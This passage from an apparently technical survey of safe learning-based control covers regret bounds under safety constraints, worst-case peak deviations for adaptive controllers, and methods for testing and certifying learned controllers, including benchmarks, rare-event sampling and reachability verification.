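In 2026, Hutchinson and colleagues proved √T regret for plants with many variables under chance constraints. Their algorithm chooses a target covariance, a matrix that shows how much each state variable and command varies and how they vary together. In steady operation, the expected cost and the chance constraints are linear in this matrix. For the one-variable plant, the cost is the variance of x plus the variance of u, and a limit of 5 degrees at δ = 0.001 caps the variance of x at about 2.6.

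After an initial period of random commands, the algorithm works as follows:

1. **Delayed estimation.** It fits the plant model by least squares, leaving out the most recent steps. The number left out grows as log T. The current policy then doesn't depend on the latest disturbances, so the state has a Gaussian distribution given the older data, and the algorithm can control the probability of crossing a limit.
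2. **Optimistic target.** A semidefinite program finds the cheapest covariance that meets the limits under a favourable reading of the data. The program may assume a smaller state variance than the fitted model predicts, by an amount that depends on the uncertainty. On the true plant, this target might break a limit.
3. **Scaling back.** The algorithm mixes the optimistic covariance with that of a known safe policy. It uses as much of the optimistic one as it can while the mixture still passes a pessimistic check, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to the variance.
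4. **Slow change.** At each step, the working target moves a fraction of order 1/√T towards the new mixture. With constants ignored, this is 0.1% per step in a run of a million, so covering 63% of the distance takes 1,000 steps. The plant's actual covariance can then keep up with the target.

The working target determines a linear controller and some random variation added to its commands. The algorithm repeats the first three steps only when the data become substantially more informative, so the number of updates grows only logarithmically.

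For example, suppose the optimistic target has a state variance of 2.6 and an allowance of 0.4, for a total of 3.0, while the safe policy has a variance of 1.4 and an allowance of 0.2, for a total of 1.6. A mixture with a share φ of the optimistic target has a total of 1.6 + 1.4·φ, so a cap of 2.6 limits φ to at most 0.71. If more data cut both allowances to a tenth of their size, this limit rises to 0.97.

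Optimism keeps the regret low because the data a policy collects reduce the uncertainty about the states and commands it uses. The total uncertainty of the targets over the run grows only logarithmically, and the proof multiplies this total by √T.

The hardest assumption to meet is that a stabilizing policy is already known and satisfies every chance constraint with a margin. In the one-variable plant with a limit of 5 degrees and a margin of 0.5, k must be within 0.73 of the true a. Engineers who know that a lies between 0.7 and 2.1 can therefore start with k = 1.4, but if they know only that it lies between 0 and 3, no starting value is sure to be close enough. With a smaller margin, the algorithm must also probe with smaller commands, so it needs a longer initial period.

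### Learning against an adversary

All these results treat disturbances as random or bounded noise. But some disturbances react to the controller, as other drivers react to a car, and their reactions may be the worst possible ones. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) models such influences as an adversary whose actions help determine the next state. The plant can be nonlinear, but it restarts after every episode. The learner tries to maximize the worst-case reward while keeping the worst-case expected total of a safety score at or above a minimum b.

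The usual method adds λ times the safety score to the reward. It can fail here because the adversary that most reduces the reward may not be the one that most reduces safety. Suppose the safety score must be at least b = 6 and a policy faces two possible adversaries. The first leaves a reward of 10 and a safety score of 5, and the second leaves 4 and 9. With λ = 1, the sums are 15 and 13. The lower sum counts as the worst case, so the method selects the second adversary and the policy appears safe. Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract λ times any shortfall below b from the reward. With λ = 30, the results are −20 and 4, so their method selects the first adversary, under which the policy is unsafe.

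Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL, picks the learner's policy under an optimistic model and the adversary's under a pessimistic one. For T episodes of H steps, its bounds on regret and on total violation both contain the factor

(β·C)ᴴ·H^1.5·√(T·Γ),

where β is the width of the confidence band, Γ is the information gain, and C depends on how sharply the plant, the model and the policies respond. The violation total counts only shortfalls, measured against the adversary the algorithm selected, which need not be the worst one for safety.

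If the bounds grow more slowly than T, the average shortfall per episode tends to zero, but the learner may still violate the constraint along the way. Ganguly and colleagues name zero violation as a goal for future work. The bounds also grow very quickly with H. If β·C were only 1.1, episodes of 500 steps would multiply the bound by 5 × 10²⁰. The evidence that the method is useful therefore comes from simulation. In balancing a pole on a cart, the method kept the cost below the threshold of 30, while an unconstrained version persistently exceeded it after about 1,000 episodes. On a pendulum task, the method stayed within the threshold but earned less reward than the unconstrained version.

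### What the rates leave out

| Result | Limit | Benchmark | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 algorithm | Every disturbance in a bounded set | Best safe linear controller | T^(2/3) |
| Schiffer and Janson | Expected next state | Best linear controller with corrections at the limits | √T, for one state and one command |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Stated probability at each step | Best stable linear controller under the same constraints | √T |
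| Ganguly and colleagues | Expected total per episode | Best policy against the worst adversary | About √T episodes at best, exponential in episode length |

The √T regret bound for plants with many variables improves on the earlier T^(2/3) bound but uses a weaker safety requirement. Over a million steps, a chance constraint with δ = 0.001 permits 1,000 expected violations of each limit, whereas the 2021 algorithm permits none while its assumptions hold and its confidence sets contain the plant. Designers can choose a smaller δ, but this worsens performance. With δ = 0.000001 and a limit of 5 degrees, k must be within 0.31 of a, which rules out the best-performing controller, k = 0.986. Hutchinson and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't directly extend to limits that must hold for every disturbance.

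The constants in these bounds can matter more than the rate at which regret grows. The full theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues includes a formula for the length of the initial period. For a one-variable plant and a run of a million steps, the formula gives more than 10²⁰ steps, even with the most favourable values of the other parameters. Schiffer and Janson use a lemma that requires the model error to be below 1/(ln T)⁴⁶. Their initial probing achieves an error of T^(−1/4), which is that small only in runs of more than about 10⁵⁷⁴ steps. Tighter proofs would probably reduce these numbers a great deal. Until then, the theorems show that √T regret is possible in the long run but do not predict the regret of any real plant.

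The 2021 bound also grows with the number of variables. It contains the factor (n²m² + n^2.5·m^1.5)·√(mn + k), for n state variables, m commands and k limits. Going from one state and one command to four states and two commands, with an upper and a lower limit on each, multiplies this factor by about 155, far more than the tenfold difference between the two rates at a million steps.

Regret can also grow slowly because the benchmark is weak. Suppose a vessel may run 10 degrees below its target but only 2 above. A linear controller must correct cold deviations as strongly as hot ones, which wastes energy. If a better safe controller would save 0.02 units per step, a learner that matches the best linear controller loses 20,000 units over a million steps, but none of that loss counts as regret against the linear benchmark. Schiffer and Janson leave open whether any algorithm can achieve √T,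 or even T^(2/3), regret against the best of all safe controllers.

Finally, these regret bounds hold only with high probability. Khodadadian and Moharrami bound the whole distribution of regret for plants with finitely many states and no safety limits, using an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of poorly explored actions. A larger bonus makes extreme regret less likely but raises the bound on average regret. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, one increase in the bonus lowers the bound on the probability that the model is badly wrong from 0.8% to less than 10⁻⁸⁰, but makes the main term in the bound on average regret nearly eight times as large.

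## Why low regret does not bound the worst excursion

The regret bounds in the previous section limit a total over the whole run. One very large deviation adds little to a total over a million steps, but it can burst a vessel. The relevant quantity for safety is the peak, the largest distance from the target at any time. For the one-variable plant, Ho worked out the smallest peak that any controller can guarantee and compared it with regret.

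### The smallest guaranteed peak

The plant is again x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t). It starts on target, and each disturbance is at most 1 degree. The engineers know only that a lies between −Δ and Δ. If they knew a exactly, the peak would be 1, as the first section showed. Without that knowledge, the smallest peak a controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

Two steps are enough to show that no controller can do better. Take Δ = 5:

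1. The controller sends its first command while x = 0. A disturbance of 1 in the same direction moves the temperature at least 1 degree off target. Since x was zero, this step reveals nothing about a.
2. The controller has to choose its second command without knowing whether a is 5 or −5. For one of these values, a·x pushes the temperature in the same direction as the command, so together they move it at least 5 degrees off target. Another disturbance of 1 in that direction makes it at least 6.

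Randomizing the commands doesn't help. Even against disturbances fixed in advance, the expected peak is at least 6 in the worst case.

The smallest guaranteed peak depends on how uncertain a is, not on how unstable the plant is. If a lies in a range of width D, that peak is 1 + D/2 degrees. The controller can cancel the known part of a, so the peak is 2 degrees whether a lies between 0 and 2, as in the first section, or between 100 and 102.

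### Cancelling the midpoint

The midpoint controller from the first section achieves this peak. At each step it applies u = −â·x, where â is the midpoint of the values of a that are still consistent with the data.

With Δ = 5, the midpoint is 0 at first. Suppose a disturbance moves the temperature deviation to 1 degree. The controller sends no command, so the next deviation is *a* plus a new disturbance. The table shows what the controller would learn from each of four possible results.

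| Next deviation | Interval left for a | Midpoint | Largest possible deviation one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 to 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5 only | 5 | 1 |

A deviation of 6 is possible only if a = 5 and the disturbance was 1, so it determines a exactly. The controller can then cancel a·x, and the deviation never again exceeds 1 degree. A smaller deviation leaves some uncertainty about a, but that uncertainty is multiplied by a smaller x.

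Ho proves a general version of this trade-off. After any step, the width of the interval times the size of the new deviation is at most the width before the step. The width starts at 10 and never grows, so this product is at most 10. The next deviation is at most 1 plus half this product, so it cannot exceed 6.

This controller is an example of consistent model chasing, which combines a procedure that designs a good controller for any single model with a selector that picks the model. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) developed the method for a much wider class of plants. The selector must always pick a model consistent with the data and change its choice only as far as new data require. With several unknown parameters, the consistent values can form a convex region instead of an interval. The selector can then pick the region's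 Steiner point, a type of centre that for an interval is the midpoint. *Chasing Nested Convex Bodies Nearly Optimally* (Bubeck, Klartag and colleagues, 2018) proved that the Steiner point is, in a certain sense, the best choice for a selector without memory.

The general theorems limit both the size of the state and the number of steps on which the plant misses its requirements, but these limits are loose. For the one-variable plant with Δ = 5, the general formula limits the deviation to about 35,000 degrees, whereas the exact limit is 6. The method did much better in simulation, where Ho and colleagues used it to swing up a pole on a cart in 900 settings with different parameters, noise and disturbances. It performed only slightly worse than the best controller that knew the true model.

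### What faster learning costs

The midpoint controller never experiments. Several common ways of learning faster, or of choosing which model to trust, lead to a higher worst-case peak on this plant.

| Rule | Worst-case peak for Δ = 5 |
|---|---|
| Cancel the midpoint | 6 |
| Send a first probe of size 1, then cancel the midpoint | 11 |
| Explore, then fix the controller | At least 11, and possibly unlimited |
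| Trust the possible value of a closest to zero | At least 9 |
| Trust an extreme value of a | At least 19 |

A probe of 1 and a disturbance of 1 move the temperature to 2 degrees without revealing anything about a. If a is 5 or −5, the next step can take the deviation to 5 × 2 + 1 = 11. The probe produces useful data, but one step too late to prevent this deviation.

Many methods explore for a set period and then commit to a fixed controller. If the probes are never larger than 1 while the temperature is on target, disturbances can cancel them all, and the controller learns nothing. Whatever value of a it then adopts, some possible value differs from it by at least 5, and disturbances can then cause deviations of 1, 6, 31, 156 and so on. Disturbances cannot cancel a probe larger than 1, but a disturbance of 1 in the same direction takes the temperature more than 2 degrees from the target,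 and the next step can take it more than 11 degrees away. A controller can avoid both outcomes if it keeps updating its estimate of a instead of committing to one value.

**Using an extreme model.** Suppose the temperature is 1 degree above target and the controller assumes a = 5, so it sends −5. If the temperature then falls to 9 degrees below target, a must lie between −5 and −3. The controller again uses one end of the interval as its estimate. If the true value is at the other end, the estimate is off by 2 and the next deviation can reach 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 degrees.

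An optimistic controller trusts the most favourable model. If performance is measured only by the peak deviation, this rule cannot choose between values of a, because the best achievable peak is the same for every known a. Adding a penalty for large commands makes the controller favour values near zero. At a deviation of 1 degree, it then assumes a = 0 and sends no command. If the deviation moves to 4 degrees, a lies between 3 and 5, and the controller assumes 3. If a is really 5, the next deviation can reach 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 degrees. The midpoint controller would have assumed 4 and kept the deviation to at most 5 degrees.

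### Low regret with an unlimited peak

Ho measures regret against a clairvoyant controller that knows *a* but not the future disturbances. Suppose first that the cost is 1 for each step on which the deviation exceeds 1.1 degrees, which never happens under the clairvoyant controller.

A modified midpoint controller adds a probe at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last and growing without limit. After the first few, each probe causes at most three costly steps, because the large deviation it creates lets the controller estimate the value of a almost exactly and quickly bring the temperature back. A run of a million steps contains 19 probes and therefore at most 57 costly steps, plus a fixed number from early in the run. Regret therefore grows only as log T, even though the peak deviation has no limit.

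The same thing happens if the cost is the size of the deviation, |x|. If the probes grow as the square root of time, regret grows as √T, the rate that the algorithms in the previous section are designed to achieve. Ho simulated such a controller for about 2.1 million steps with Δ = 5 and 80 strategies for choosing *a* and the disturbances. Regret never exceeded about 50,000, or 0.024 degrees per step on average. The last probe was large enough to move the temperature by more than 10,000 degrees.

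Ho and colleagues pointed out a related problem in 2021. The average number of violations per step can go to zero while the total keeps growing. A plant that breaks its limits at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on does so 1,000 times in the first million steps, which is only 0.1% of them.

### The smallest peak with growing regret

The midpoint controller can have high regret even though its peak is as small as possible. Suppose Δ = 5, the true a is 1, and the only disturbance moves the temperature to 1/6 of a degree.

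The midpoint is 0, so the controller applies no input. Because a = 1, the temperature stays at 1/6. The new data are consistent with any a between −5 and 7. That range includes the whole original interval, so the interval does not narrow, and every later step is the same. A controller that knew a would have removed the deviation immediately. Regret therefore grows by 1/6 per step and reaches about 167,000 after a million steps.

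If the cost is |x|, the controller with the unlimited peak thus ranks better on regret than the one with the smallest guaranteed peak. From about 42,000 steps onward, the midpoint controller's regret in this example is higher than the highest regret Ho found for the probing controller, although the midpoint controller always keeps the temperature within 1/6 of a degree of the target.

This result for the midpoint controller does not show that a peak of 6 always requires such high regret. A single extra command of 0.4 would move the temperature from 1/6 to 0.57. Within two steps, the data would narrow the interval to about −0.8 to 2.8, which has a midpoint of 1, so the controller would then remove the deviation. A calculation over all possible values of a and the disturbance shows that the extra command leaves the worst-case peak at 6.

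On some other plants, safety makes linear regret unavoidable. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) gives the example of a device that may be healthy or worn. A command u, between 0 and 1, earns a reward of u. It also uses u² of a limited thermal reserve if the device is worn, and none if it is healthy. The controller's only evidence of the device's condition is a noisy sensor whose average reading is u on a worn device and 0 on a healthy one.

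Suppose the reserve is 100 and the run lasts T = 10,000 steps. A controller that knows the device is healthy can earn 10,000. One that must also protect a worn device can earn only 1,000, by sending 0.1 at every step. To earn more, it must first gather evidence that the device is healthy, but the commands that provide this evidence would use up a worn device's reserve. If the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 5, the controller can gather at most 2 nats of evidence before it has to risk damaging a worn device, however long the run. Reducing that risk to 1 in T² takes about 18 nats. By Saligrama's bound, the controller therefore has at least a 6.8% chance of staying in the cautious regime for the whole run on a healthy device. Its expected loss is at least about 600, and this minimum grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

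Low regret becomes possible again if the controller can repeat an experiment that is safe and informative. In Saligrama's braking example, full braking is both, and regret grows only slightly faster than √T.

### How far the result extends

Ho's exact result is for a plant with one variable. Ho conjectures that with n variables, the smallest guaranteed peak grows roughly as Δⁿ, which would be on the order of 125 for Δ = 5 and three variables. The exact value is unknown even for two variables.

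The actuator in the model is unrealistically strong. After an excursion to 6 degrees with a = 5, the controller needs a command of −30. A cooler limited to 10 would leave a deviation of 20, which would keep growing. Actuator limits can only raise the smallest guaranteed peak, so 1 + Δ may underestimate it for a real plant.

Disturbances such as draughts do not respond to the controller. This weakens the argument against commitment, since random disturbances would be very unlikely to cancel every probe. It has less effect on the lower bound of 6, which needs only two large disturbances. If a = 5 and disturbances are equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, the midpoint controller has a 5% chance of exceeding 5 degrees by the second step.

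The case against probing also depends on using the peak as the criterion. Rantzer (2025), in *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems*, instead sums squared deviations over the run and weighs them against the energy of the disturbances. In the one-variable version, the controller is given the size of a but not its sign or the actuator's direction, and the optimal controller experiments. With |a| = 1.4, a deviation of 1 degree and no data, it can send 1.4 or −1.4 with equal probability. Before any disturbance is added, the next deviation is either 0 or 2.8 degrees. This criterion allows the larger deviation because better control later can make up for it.

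The unknown actuator is another reason to experiment, since a controller cannot learn what an actuator does without using it. Ho's controller is given the actuator's effect from the start, but *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) treats a known plant with one actuator whose effect is uncertain. In a simulation with two state variables, Rantzer's controller did nothing for three steps because exploring was not yet worthwhile. It then randomized its command for one step and quickly learned the actuator's effect.

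A regret bound can imply stability under some conditions. In *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) study controllers of the form u = −K·x, where K may change over time but does not depend on the data. They prove that if regret grows no faster than linearly, deviations die out once disturbances stop. The cost must penalize every deviation, because heavy discounting can hide an unstable plant. Even with stability, the peak deviation can still be too high for many plants. For example, if a − k = 0.99, the one-variable plant is stable, but a constant disturbance of 1 degree eventually pushes it nearly 100 degrees off target.

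### Regret bounds that come with limits

Low regret alone allows an unlimited peak, but the algorithms of Hutchinson and colleagues and of Schiffer and Janson must also respect limits at every step. Those limits, rather than the regret bound, protect against large deviations. A chance constraint would rule out the growing probes in Ho's example. For a linear plant with Gaussian disturbances in steady operation, it also makes very large deviations rare. In the earlier example, the constraint with a limit of 5 degrees capped the standard deviation at 1.62 degrees, so the probability of a deviation beyond 10 degrees is below one in a billion at each step.

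These algorithms also start with more information than Ho's controller does. If a can be anywhere between −5 and 5, no fixed gain k can serve as the safe starting controller that Hutchinson and colleagues require. If the range is only −0.5 to 0.5, sending no commands keeps the peak to 2 degrees, and the midpoint controller lowers it to 1.5.

### Checking safety and regret separately

Engineers should state and check the safety requirement and the regret bound separately. They should compare regret only among controllers that meet the safety requirement, as with minimax regret over a list of models.

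For the one-variable plant with Δ = 5, the limit determines which controllers are allowed. A limit of 11 degrees allows both the midpoint controller and one that starts with a probe of 1, and regret is a reasonable way to choose between them. A limit of 8 degrees allows a first probe of at most 0.4. With a limit of 5 degrees, no controller is safe for every possible a, however low its regret. The engineers would first have to use evidence from outside the run to narrow the range of a to a width of at most 8.

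## Testing a learned controller

A proof covers a model of the plant, but the owner depends on a particular trained policy running on a particular computer and connected to real equipment. Engineers usually begin with tests in which a failure does no harm, then move step by step towards the plant itself.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark simulation | How learning methods compare on standard tasks | Whether any of them suits this plant |
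| Detailed plant simulation | How the policy handles this plant's known faults and delays | Effects missing from the simulator |
| Search for failing cases | That the policy can fail, and how | How many failures the search missed |
| Formal verification | A property of every case within a stated model, region and period | Whether the model matches the plant |
| Hardware in the loop | Timing and communication errors in the control computer | How the real equipment responds |
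| Supervised trials | Performance under the conditions of the trial | Rare conditions and rare failures |

### Benchmarks and their costs

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains simulated robots that must reach goals or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ji, Zhang and colleagues presented its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium*, in 2023, and Oh and colleagues used it for the filter tests described earlier. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), a robot incurs a cost in these tasks when it touches or moves a hazard, leaves a permitted region or exceeds a speed limit. The learner must keep the expected total cost per episode within a budget, often 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that limits cost at each step instead, so its tests had to convert the budget d into a per-step threshold of d(1 − γ), which is 0.25 for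 d = 25 and γ = 0.99.

Two other benchmarks are closer to engineering practice. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a cart-pole and quadrotors with explicit constraints and equations that a controller can query. Testers can repeat the same disturbance to the commands, the measurements or the robot's mass. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that these options make safe-control-gym more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving from simulation to hardware. The Real-World RL suite, released by Google researchers in 2020, adds delays, sensor noise, changing physical parameters and safety constraints to standard simulated tasks.

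In *CRAX*, the broadest recent comparison, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that runs on graphics processors. They trained seven safe methods ten times each on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. No method was best overall. PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty λ described earlier, met the budget on 96% of the 24 task versions but earned the highest reward of any safe method on only two. P3O, which increases a penalty on cost while the policy violates the constraint, earned the highest reward on eight but met the budget on only 71%. When the policies worked from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

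*RECREG* (2026) reports violation rates for Safety Gym instead of comparing costs with a budget. On an easy navigation task, the violation rate was 5.6% for an unconstrained learner and 0.4% and 0.5% for the two most cautious methods, whose returns were about a quarter lower. On a harder version, caution reduced the violation rate from 18.8% to between 1% and 2%, but it also reduced the return by more than 60%.

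### What an average hides

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. If each step beyond a safety limit costs 1, a policy could violate the limit throughout three 1,000-step episodes, obey it in the other 125 and still pass. This test therefore has the weakness described earlier for expected-cost budgets.

Averaging over training runs can hide a bad policy. (Researchers call these runs "seeds", after the number that starts each run's random choices.) Suppose nine runs produce policies with an average cost of 10 and a tenth produces one with an average cost of 150. The overall average is 24, but the owner installs only one policy, and it might be the tenth.

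A cost can also fail to reflect how severe a violation was. In CRAX, a robot that exceeds its speed limit by 1% for 20 steps incurs the same cost as one that moves at twice the limit for 20 steps. Other CRAX costs, such as the one for exceeding a height limit, grow with the size of the violation.

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report the share of episodes that exceed the budget of 25 and the share with severe overruns, which exceed four times the budget. In the densest traffic of a driving simulator, policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in 39.2% of episodes and had severe overruns in 31.6%, so about four in five overruns were severe. Adding a reward based on an image model's assessment of each scene cut severe overruns to 19.4% of episodes, but in the easiest setting the same change raised them from 14.0% to 32.7%.

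A controller can also keep its cost low by doing very little. With the added reward, 28.6% of episodes in dense traffic had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. On a simulated racetrack, no car completed any of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. The average costs of the six groups of policies had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance their cars travelled, so a stationary car would have ranked as the safest on cost alone.

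These comparisons also need enough training runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a method's final score was about ±90% of the mean with two runs, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to give similar scores, which made the interval narrower than with 20 runs. When Tetteh and Fleming trained the same configuration a second time, the rate of severe overruns changed by 7 to 8 percentage points.

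### Simulating the actual plant

A detailed simulator reproduces one plant's pumps, valves, delays and known faults, so engineers can test a stuck valve or a failed sensor without damaging anything. They first have to check the simulator against the plant's records, but a simulator can match those records and still be wrong. As the first section showed, if the old controller always sent u = −x, its records fit a plant with a = 1.4 and b = 1 as well as one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. Suppose the plant has the first pair of values and the simulator uses the second. Under a gentler new policy, u = −0.3·x, the deviation shrinks by a quarter at each step in the simulator but grows by 10% at each step on the plant. To tell the two apart, engineers need records in which the commands varied independently of the state, such as those from planned, supervised tests.

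### How long a failure-free test must last

If each trial fails with probability p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Jun and Joa's parking filter, for example, had no collisions in 100 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%.

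If a plant runs continuously with a constant failure rate, T hours without a failure give an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour. Showing that the plant fails less than once in 100,000 hours therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years on one plant. A 90-day trial lasts 2,160 hours and can rule out only rates above about one failure in 720 hours. (The section on certification covers the rates regulators require.)

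A good controller can fail such a test by chance. If its true rate is one failure in a million hours, ten times better than required, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 hours. A test that allows one failure takes about 474,000 hours.

Thirty identical plants could accumulate 300,000 hours in 14 months, but the calculation assumes the hours are independent and representative. Plants in the same city have the same weather, so thirty plants provide evidence about only one or two summers. Installing a new policy restarts the count unless engineers can show that the old hours still apply, and a controller that keeps learning has no fixed failure rate to measure.

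Testers must also decide what counts as a trial. Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes on each of ten trained policies, and all the episodes were safe. Without their proof, these tests put an upper bound of 0.3% per episode on the failure rate of any one of those policies. When estimating how often the training procedure produces an unsafe policy, each policy is one trial, so there are only ten trials and the upper bound is 26%.

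Testing is much faster in simulation than on a real plant. CRAX reaches about a million steps a second on its faster tasks. At that speed, a simulator could test a controller that acts ten times a second for 300,000 simulated hours in about three hours. The resulting bound would apply only to failures that the simulator can reproduce.

### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can also look for failures directly. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes falsification (looking for individual failing runs) from verification (proving correctness) and from estimating the probability of failure.

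*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find likely disturbances that make the system fail. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce such disturbances. In simulation, both methods found rare failures, while ordinary random testing found none. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in data, to characterize and help explain the failures. Engineers can replay each failing run to look for its cause. Failures may still exist in conditions the search did not cover, even if it finds none.

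Estimating the probability p that a run fails is harder. With N ordinary simulations, the relative error of the estimate is about √((1 − p)/(p·N)), so the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows roughly as 1/p, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) points out. If p is 1 in 100,000, an error of 10% takes about 10 million runs.

One remedy is to divide the rare event into more common steps. Suppose a vessel must stay below 90 degrees, and engineers set levels at 70, 75, 80, 85 and 90. They save the state of every run that reaches 70 degrees, start new runs from those states with fresh disturbances, and repeat this at each level. If one run in ten reaches 70 degrees, and one in ten then reaches each level from the one before, the probability of reaching 90 degrees is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per level, the relative error is about 21% at best.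 Ordinary simulation would need 2.2 million runs for the same accuracy.

Splitting helps only if failures build up gradually. If the usual cause is a valve that sticks without warning, a run that has reached 70 degrees may be no more likely to fail than one at 60.

Importance sampling instead draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures common, then weights each failing run by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the artificial one. Suppose a failure occurs when a single Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 degree exceeds 4.26 degrees, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the engineers shift the mean of the distribution to 4.26 degrees, half the samples fail, and about 480 samples are enough to estimate the failure probability with an error of 10%. In the numerical examples of *Efficient rare event estimation for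 multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), a method that automatically adjusts the artificial distribution gave accurate estimates of probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000.

The estimate depends on knowing how often extreme disturbances occur. If the standard deviation is really 1.2 degrees, failures are about 19 times as common as calculated. The artificial distribution must also cover every way of failing. If a disturbance below −4.26 degrees also causes a failure, sampling only around +4.26 finds half the true probability, and the error is not visible in the samples.

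### Verifying a policy on an unknown plant

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine sampling with formal verification to check policies on plants whose equations are unknown:

1. They train a neural network to predict the plant's next state.
2. They run the policy from 1,000 random starting states and measure how far each run departs from its prediction. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a band around the predicted path. With one error score per run, a band as wide as the 901st smallest error contains a new run with a probability of at least 90%.
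3. They predict the path from each of 2,000 new starting states and check whether the band around it contains any unsafe state.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that a run stays safe for K steps:

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)))·(1 − α)·(1 − δ).

Here V is the number of the N new starting states that pass the check, α is the permitted chance that a run leaves the band, and δ allows for bad luck in sampling the starting states. The experiments use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the bound cannot exceed 83% even if every starting state passes.

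The 1,000 runs in step 2 already provide stronger evidence than the theorem. If none of them breaks a limit, the 3/n rule bounds the failure probability at 0.3%, compared with the 17% that the theorem leaves open. The band is more useful during training, because the learning algorithm can use a band that comes close to an unsafe state to identify which behaviour to change, even when there are no failures to learn from.

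The theorem also assumes that the 90% guarantee holds for every starting state. Ordinary conformal prediction provides it only on average across starting states, so all the errors could come from the hottest tenth of them.

Ma and colleagues tested seven simulated settings, with 3 to 72 variables. On the cart-pole, they obtained a useful bound for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds). No policy from the other methods had a useful bound beyond 20 steps. Two other methods had long verified horizons on the quadrotors, but only because their quadrotors hardly moved. The evidence of safety over longer periods comes from ordinary test runs. All the results assume that the controller can measure the state perfectly.

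### Certifying a learned reachability function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can use a neural network instead of the grid described earlier. The network approximates a value function W, which is negative at states from which the plant can reach a target region and zero everywhere else. The exact W satisfies a differential equation at every state.

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on how far a trained network departs from this equation. They write the network as a formula and give it to a solver, which looks for any state in a chosen region where the departure exceeds 0.1. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network's value is within 0.1/λ of the true W throughout the region, where λ is the discount rate. In their example λ is 1 per second, so the proof guarantees that the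 plant can reach the target from every state in the region where the network's value is below −0.1.

The example is a mass with a limited driving force, and its state is its position and velocity. The equations are known exactly, and there are no disturbances. The solver found no violation for positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5.

The proof has no fixed time horizon, but discounting creates a practical one. In this example, W is never below −0.5, and its size shrinks by a factor of e for each second the plant needs to reach the target. If the plant needs more than about 1.6 seconds, W is between −0.1 and 0, too close to zero for the certificate to be reliable. Solanki and colleagues chose a conservative tolerance of 0.1, and the network differed from a numerical solution by only about 0.01. A certified tolerance of 0.01 would extend the horizon to about 3.9 seconds.

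The error bound is not enough to prove that a state cannot reach the target, because W is exactly zero at such a state and no error margin can separate zero from a very small negative number. This matters if the target is a region the plant must avoid.

Solanki and colleagues leave larger systems to future work. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reports a hardware test on a racing drone with 12 state variables. Its certification methods can run during operation and check only the area around the current state, which avoids certifying the whole state space in advance.

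### From a simplified model to the full plant

Designers often train a policy on a simplified model because the full one is slow to simulate. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) calculate how much of a safety guarantee still holds when the policy is used in the full model. In their quadrotor example, the simplified model lets the policy set the pitch angle directly. In the full model, a conventional inner controller has to turn the quadrotor to the requested angle.

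If the policy stays within its limits for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ on the simplified model, the probability on the full model is at least

1 − δ − L·(e₀ + β·D)/(1 − α).

The inner controller starts with an error of e₀ in tracking the requested angle. A share α of the error remains after each step, and a change in the request adds β times the size of that change. D is the total change in the request over the run. L measures how strongly an angle error affects the probabilities of the next position and speed. The proof bounds the mismatch between the two models at each step and sums these bounds over the run.

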